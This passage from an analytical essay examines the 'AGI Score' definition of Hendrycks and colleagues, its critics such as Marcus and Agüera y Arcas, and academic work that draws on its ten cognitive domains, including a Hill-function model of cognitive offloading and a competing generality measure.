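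Marcus and the other two cite the 2025 definition for its standards and don't mention 27% or 57%. They summarize Hendrycks and colleagues as reaffirming that robustness, generalization beyond curated benchmarks and resistance to systematic failure are essential to AGI. The definition does call for robustness checks on many tests, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that solving a dataset is different from solving a task. But the summary is generous, because the cell closest to measuring how a system copes with the unfamiliar is adaptation, which is worth one point, and a system can earn that point by sorting cards.

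Marcus's two positions are compatible as long as no model scores 100%. He grants in the essay that general intelligence "would presumably entail strong benchmark performance", which makes good results necessary but not sufficient. On that view, GPT-5's 57% is evidence against its being an AGI, but a score of 100% would leave the question open. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, write that 100% "signifies AGI". If a model reached that score, Marcus would have to give up either that sentence or the essay's claim that benchmark results aren't sufficient "even across many tasks". He could argue that hand-graded tasks are harder to game than benchmarks, which is partly true, but named tests with fixed pass marks decide many of the points.

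Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set up their tasks and correct their mistakes. The AGI Score hardly covers these weaknesses, with only one point for planning and none for pursuing a goal over weeks. A model could earn most of the 43 points GPT-5 lacks and still have all these weaknesses.

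Some of the essay's other evidence is less convincing. It cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Slow economic gains may mean that models are unreliable, but they may also mean that companies are slow to adopt them. The definition Marcus signed also deliberately leaves out economic effects.

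The passage on mathematics is out of date. It attributes proofs of isolated Erdős problems, some of which had stayed open because few people worked on them, to rapid search through known techniques. Obscurity can't explain OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

### What the score offers the other side

People who think AGI has arrived can also find support in the paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues write that current systems are "far smarter" than well-educated people on some specific tasks. But excelling at some tasks doesn't bring a system to 100%, so these people would do better to reject the pass marks.

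In Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

The AGI Score combines breadth with level of performance, because a system earns points for an ability only if it reaches the pass mark. Counting the domains in which a model earned any points is a crude way to look at breadth alone. GPT-4 earned points in 6 of the 10 and GPT-5 in 9. Both models look much more general by that count than by their scores of 27% and 57%, and with easier tests GPT-4's zero for reasoning might disappear too. The count shows how much of the gap to 100% comes from the level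 of performance required. It doesn't show that Agüera y Arcas is right, because GPT-5 still has no points for long-term memory storage.

The disagreement extends to workarounds. Musser reports that language models can call on other software to make up for their weaknesses, so language gives them access to an ever-wider range of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of help hides a gap. Someone who accepts the first view will therefore reject the zero for memory as well as the pass marks.

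Two AGI pioneers in the same article want more from AGI than a score of 100% requires. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less material than the whole internet, and Ben Goertzel thinks OpenAI's Astra still lacks a creative spark. The AGI Score doesn't limit training data, and its closest test of creativity is listing ideas quickly.

### Academic work on the domains

Fourati made the most direct academic use of the scores, calculating a stricter average from the published results without grading the models again. Other researchers have worked with the ten domains or the theory behind them.

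Jolakoski and colleagues want to know whether people who hand their thinking over to AI could permanently lose some of their ability to reason unaided. Their model has three quantities that change over time, namely human fluid intelligence, human crystallized intelligence, and the overall capability of machines. Each human ability affects its own growth and the growth of the other. Machine capability changes the strength of these effects through a Hill function, whose standard form is

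Mⁿ / (Kⁿ + Mⁿ)

Here M is machine capability, and K and n are constants. The function is close to 0 when M is small, reaches one half when M equals K, and levels off toward 1. In one version of the model, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge until there is no longer a stable state with healthy levels of both. In another, reasoning and knowledge rise and fall in a lasting cycle. These results follow from the equations, and the researchers stress that long-term evidence about real people is scarce.

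One paper cites the ten domains as a proposed framework for machines, then reduces them to two dimensions, fluid and crystallized intelligence, to keep the mathematics manageable. It supports this choice with research on how human abilities change with age, which can't show that machine abilities group in the same way. If On-the-Spot Reasoning represented fluid intelligence, and General Knowledge, Reading and Writing, and Mathematical Ability together represented crystallized intelligence, GPT-4 would score 0% on fluid and 60% on crystallized, and GPT-5 would score 70% and 97%. This would leave out the six domains in which GPT-5 earned only 21 of 60 points, including its zero for memory storage.

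Da Pelo and colleagues build a separate measure of generality from CHC theory. They give a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five areas, depending on whether it covers the area not at all, partly or fully. Four of the areas are cognitive, and the fifth combines the senses with movement:

Generality = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive areas) + 0.5 × (senses and movement)

The two measures share a theory but weight the abilities very differently:

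| Ability | Weight in the AGI Score | Weight in the generality measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 12.5% |
| Reasoning | 10% | 12.5% |
| Vision | 10% | 12.5%, plus part of the last row |
| Language, general knowledge and hearing | 30% | 12.5% |
| Working memory and long-term memory | 30% | 0% |
| Speed | 10% | 0% |
| Senses and movement | 0% as a separate area | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues leave memory and speed out of this measure because they intend to cover them elsewhere in their framework. They give the body half the weight because they consider it central to human thought, whereas the AGI Score leaves out almost all of it. CHC theory includes both kinds of abilities, so it can't be used to decide which choice is right.

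The coarse marks also make the generality measure sensitive to single judgments. GPT-5 might get 1 for mathematics and for language and 0.5 for reasoning and for vision, an average of 0.75. With 0 for senses and movement, its generality would be about 0.38. But senses and movement also includes vision, so another grader might give it 0.5 there, raising its generality to about 0.63.

The framework also compares a system's performance with that of people, and outperforming them lowers the result. The score for response time is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the difference between the system's time and the human time, divided by the human time. A model that answers in a tenth of the time a person needs has d = 0.9 and scores only 0.53. The same speed would earn full credit under the AGI Score. Da Pelo and colleagues are looking for systems that could help explain human thought, so a machine that calculates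 much faster than any person doesn't suit their purpose well.
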